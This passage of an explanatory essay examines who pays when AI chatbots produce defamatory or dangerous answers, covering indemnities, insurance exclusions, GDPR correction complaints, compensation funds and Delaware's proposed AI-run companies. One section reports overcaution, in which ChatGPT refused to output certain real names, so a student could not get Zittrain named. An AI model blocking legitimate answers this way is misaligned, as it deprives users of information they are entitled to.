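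How much the source website should pay depends on what it published. The newspaper in Firm X's case printed nothing false and had no sensible way to stop someone else's software from confusing two firms. A website that made up the accusation should pay, since it could have prevented all the harm by not publishing. But such websites are sometimes anonymous or have no money, and then either the AI company or the person it harmed must bear the cost.

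### Contracts and insurance

A company that has to pay Firm X may be able to pass on the loss through an indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone else's losses. The developer may have given one to the service, or the service to the developer. These promises are often narrow. In 2023, for example, Microsoft promised to defend paying customers of its AI tools against copyright claims, but not against defamation claims.

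Companies that understand the risks can use such contracts to assign the loss to whichever of them can prevent it more cheaply. A large developer can also use one to push the loss onto a small customer. Either way, the contract does not bind Firm X, which can still sue the service.

American businesses usually have a commercial general liability policy with two main parts. Coverage A pays for bodily injury and property damage, which Sentence B could cause, and Coverage B pays for certain other injuries, including libel, which Sentence A could involve. Until recently these policies seldom mentioned AI, so insurers could have to cover its mistakes without having charged for the risk.

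In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), form CG 40 47 excludes both kinds of claim and CG 40 48 excludes only those under Coverage B. A grocer whose policy included CG 40 48 would therefore still be covered for a poisoning but not for a chatbot's libel. A third form, CG 35 08, applies to separate cover for products and completed work, and excludes injury and damage arising from generative AI.

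Insurers have an understandable reason for wanting these exclusions. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that AI can turn one mistake into thousands of identical claims at once, and that insurers have little past experience to set prices from. But the wording is broad enough that a builder who used AI for a single estimate might lose cover for a later claim about the project, as *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) points out.

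The same article reports that Trades Coverage, which sells insurance, had found 4,078 state records of generative AI exclusions by 31 July 2026, 2,369 of them in force, compared with none in mid-2025. Rosanes's *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (2026) adds that Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Berkshire Hathaway and W.R. Berkley had all filed exclusions by April. The headline goes further than this evidence, because a filing lets an insurer use an exclusion but does not show how many policies contain it. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

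Other policies may not fill the gap. Berkley has an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of policy, including errors and omissions insurance, which normally covers careless professional advice. Cyber insurance usually pays after a security incident or data breach, so it will not usually cover a chatbot that invents a damaging fact, according to Ropes & Gray's *Old policies for new technology*. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* warns that cover can depend on how the injured person's lawyers describe the claim.

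Some insurers sell cover for chatbot errors. Armilla's *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* describes a policy that would have covered Air Canada's loss if the airline's chatbot had performed worse than expected. In the same article, a broker says a general policy worth $5 million might pay only $25,000 for AI losses. That is less than the value of one contract Wolf River Electric says it lost.

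Exclusions give a business more reason to check its chatbot, because it would have to pay for mistakes itself. But if a small business can't pay, Firm X gets nothing. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* proposes that insurers require good safeguards as a condition of full cover. This seems better for injured people, since it encourages care and keeps money available to compensate them. But it only works if insurers can tell good safeguards from bad ones, which will be hard while they still struggle to measure the risk.

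### Would liability silence useful answers?

Many critics of liability fear, with good economic reason, that AI companies would stop their systems from discussing real people and firms. In the invented example, 19,900 of the 20,000 accusations are true. If each true one saves its reader $100, readers save $1.99 million in total. A free search engine that gave the same answers might earn only $1 per accusation, or $20,000. If it had to pay $200,000 for the errors left after checking, it would do better to drop every accusation, even though the public would lose far more than it gained. A subscription service has less reason to do this because it can charge readers for some of the value they receive.

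The argument for liability is that without it, the company keeps the income while strangers bear the harm from its errors. Competition doesn't solve this, because Firm X is not the company's customer and readers seldom find out that an accusation was false. The service might lose more business by being slow than by being wrong about someone else.

There is some evidence for both effects. In late 2024 ChatGPT would not produce certain names, including those of the American law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain and the Australian mayor Brian Hood. A student looking for Zittrain's work could not get an answer that named him. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged another name, David Mayer, by mistake. In November 2025 Google withdrew its model Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people could try it out, after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that it had produced a fabricated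 allegation of sexual misconduct against her. Google kept the model available to developers by other routes.

These examples show that complaints can lead companies to remove true answers along with false ones. They don't show that liability would have this effect on a large scale, because the filter covered only a few known names and no court had ordered it.

Germany offers some evidence against the gloomier predictions. Despite Google's warnings to the Munich court, its AI Mode was still answering questions about the Aachen doctor three months after the ruling, though Google may have been waiting for its planned appeal before making larger changes. The doctor's complaints alone achieved nothing, which supports the view that some companies will leave errors in place unless someone makes them pay. A better test would compare how often the same systems refuse to answer questions about named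 people in Germany and in the United States.

People worry about small developers partly because of legal fees. Damages rise with the number of people a system harms, but defending a single lawsuit can cost a company with a thousand users as much as one with a billion. This is a reason to make weak claims cheap to dismiss rather than to excuse small developers altogether, because a false accusation does Firm X the same harm whatever the size of the company whose system made it.

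### Correcting the record

A duty to correct a falsehood after notice, like the one in Volokh's proposal, avoids much of this problem. Firm X knows that it never settled a fraud case, so it can give the company the missing fact with little effort, and the company does not have to drop true accusations about other firms. However, the complaint may come too late to prevent the loss, as it did in MacIsaac's case.

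European data protection law gives people another way to demand a correction. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT about himself, it falsely answered that he had murdered two of his children and tried to murder the third. Irish Legal News' *GDPR complaint after ChatGPT accuses man of murdering children* reports that the answer also contained true details, including the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town.

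The privacy group noyb (2025) complained on Holmen's behalf to Norway's data protection authority on 20 March 2025. The complaint relied on Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and take every reasonable step to erase or correct mistakes. This rule suits hallucinations because Holmen does not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI knew about the answer, or that a third person read it.

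Correcting a model is harder than correcting a record in a database. *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, from heise online, reports that in a case noyb brought in 2024 over a wrong date of birth, OpenAI said it could block certain prompts but could not correct the date. ChatGPT has since stopped repeating the story about Holmen, and noyb attributes this to ChatGPT's ability to search the internet. The false association may still be in the model, so noyb wants the data protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model.

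The complaint was still pending in late November 2026, twenty months after it began. noyb's case page lists Ireland's Data Protection Commission as the lead authority and shows no updates after 30 June 2025. The commission may also be getting slower as its workload grows. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints*, people contacted it 45% more often in 2025 than in 2024, largely because they were using AI to write their complaints.

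A company that breaks the GDPR can be fined up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations* notes. The fine is a strong reason to correct errors, but it does not go to the injured person, who has to claim compensation separately. The regulation also protects only living people, so it would not help Firm X.

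### Funds and companies run by AI

A compensation fund could pay injured people without making them prove who was at fault. The United States has one for certain vaccine injuries, which it finances with a tax of 75 cents for each disease a dose protects against. Developers could pay a similar levy on their systems' answers. A fund would suit Sentence B better than Sentence A, because doctors can confirm that a mushroom poisoned someone. For Sentence A, the fund would have to decide whether the accusation was false and how many customers it had driven away, which are the hardest parts of a lawsuit. Developers would also have less reason to improve their systems unless those whose systems made more errors paid more.

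A more radical proposal is to let the AI system itself be the defendant. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) presents legal personhood for AI as a practical answer to responsibility gaps. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, July 2026) describes a plan to try something close to this. An AI agent would manage an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, which could own property and be sued in its own name. Each AIC would have a single owner, and Delaware would allow AICs only in a supervised 30-month trial.

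The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), addresses the problem that nobody knew the statement was false. It would presume that an AIC knows any fact its agent holds or can derive from its abilities and training. Suppose an AIC ran the business-information service, and its agent could have worked out that the fraud case concerned another firm. Firm X could then start with a presumption that the AIC knew Sentence A was false. A court might not accept that presumption if the plaintiff were a public figure, though, because a state can't set aside the constitutional rule on actual malice.

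The owner would generally not have to pay the AIC's debts as long as the company had enough capital. The owner would lose this protection by using the company for fraud or a willful violation of the law, or by letting it work outside its stated purpose. How much Firm X could recover would therefore depend heavily on the minimum capital, which Delaware's secretary of state would set. If the minimum were $100,000, an AIC holding little more could not cover the cancelled contracts that Wolf River describes.

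The draft would also require the owner to top up the company's capital when its liabilities grow, and would let creditors enforce that duty. It is unclear whether this would make the owner pay for a large judgment after all. Jenkins (2026) reports that the law professor Ann Lipton doubts the AIC would give owners the protection they want. Jenkins himself objects to giving them that protection.

Legal personality also adds little if the AIC has no money except what its owner puts in. A law could require companies to hold capital or insurance against their AI systems' errors without making those systems legal persons. The Delaware plan has useful safeguards, including a log of the AIC's activities and a requirement that consumer protection law apply in full. But The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that the plan's two authors are the official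 who would oversee the trial and the founder of a company helping to build it. According to Spotlight Delaware (2026), legislators will probably not receive the bill until 2027.
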